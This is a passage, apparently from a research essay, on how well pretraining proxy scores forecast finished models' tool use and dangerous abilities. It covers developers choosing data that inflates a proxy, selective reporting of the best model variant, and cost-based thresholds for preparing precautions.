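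These studies concern how models rank, whereas Pimpale and colleagues forecast the scores themselves, and the change in training made those forecasts much less accurate. A base model can keep its rank even if every finished model improves by 20 points. Zhang and colleagues followed pretraining with only a short round of fine-tuning on function calls, so nobody knows how well their proxies would rank recipes after a long stage of reinforcement learning.

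### Data chosen to raise the proxy

A proxy also becomes a less reliable forecast if developers choose training data to raise it. In 2024, the weighted totals of the three data recipes ran from 45.01 to 45.57. CHID, a test of Chinese idioms, has a published weight of about 0.22. If a developer added text full of Chinese idioms and gained 3 points on CHID, the total would rise by about 0.66, enough to move the lowest-scoring recipe to first place, but there would be no reason to expect the model to use tools any better.

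This can happen unintentionally. A developer who tries a hundred data mixtures and keeps the one with the highest total will tend to pick one that helps the six proxy tasks in particular. The risk is small if the developer tries only three.

I know of no experiment that measures this effect for tool-use proxies, but similar effects appear in public benchmarks. König and colleagues point out that newer model families need less compute to reach a given score, and that their training data increasingly resembles the benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, whom they cite, fine-tuned both older and newer models on data relevant to the test and found that training for the test explained an important part of the apparent progress in efficiency. A curve fitted to public scores over time will therefore overstate the gain in general ability.

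König and colleagues cite evidence that some companies test many private variants of a model and publish only the best score. If ten variants are equally good and chance moves each score by about 1 point, the best score will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

A developer can limit this problem by keeping some proxy tasks out of every decision about data and checking them only at the end. If scores rise only on the tasks used to choose data, the gain is probably specific to those tasks.

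### Warning of a dangerous ability

Evaluators can't use a ranking to predict whether a model will have a dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking, because the ranking can be exactly right whether all of the finished models have the ability or none do. The weighted total has no threshold that indicates danger.

The costs of error differ as well. Swapping two recipes whose scores are half a point apart costs a developer half a point. Missing an onset means that a company may release a model, or use it internally, without the protections it would otherwise have put in place. If a needless precaution costs *c* and a missed onset costs *m*, precautions are worth taking once the probability of onset exceeds

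c / (c + m)

If missing an onset is 39 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for preparing is a 2.5% probability of onset. A 95% interval leaves that much probability below its lower end, so the evaluator should prepare for the early end of the forecast and pay little attention to its middle.

Pimpale and colleagues' Cybench forecast shows the difference this makes, if 90% is taken as a stand-in for a level of concern. An evaluator who planned around the central date would have been ready in December 2026, about ten months after Claude Opus 4.6 came out. One who planned around the lower end of the interval would have been ready in April, still two months late, because the interval did not extend early enough.

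A forecast can seem wrong and still be good enough for a warning. The median respondent in the Epoch AI survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical and biological weapons from medium to high in 2025. OpenAI did raise it. One event can't show that 30% was too low, and a 30% chance was already more than enough reason to prepare.

Average error is a poor way to choose a method for this job, because it treats a forecast 15 points too low the same as one 15 points too high. It would be better to report how many onsets the method missed, how much notice it gave for the rest, and how often it raised a false alarm in models that never gained the ability, as Howe did for induction.

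Proxies can still help evaluators decide when to begin expensive direct tests. Those tests should use the best scaffold available, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed only about half its ability on SWE-bench Verified with a simple one. Evaluators should repeat the tests after reinforcement learning and make many attempts at each task. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row, but someone who can make 1,000 attempts with it will almost certainly succeed.
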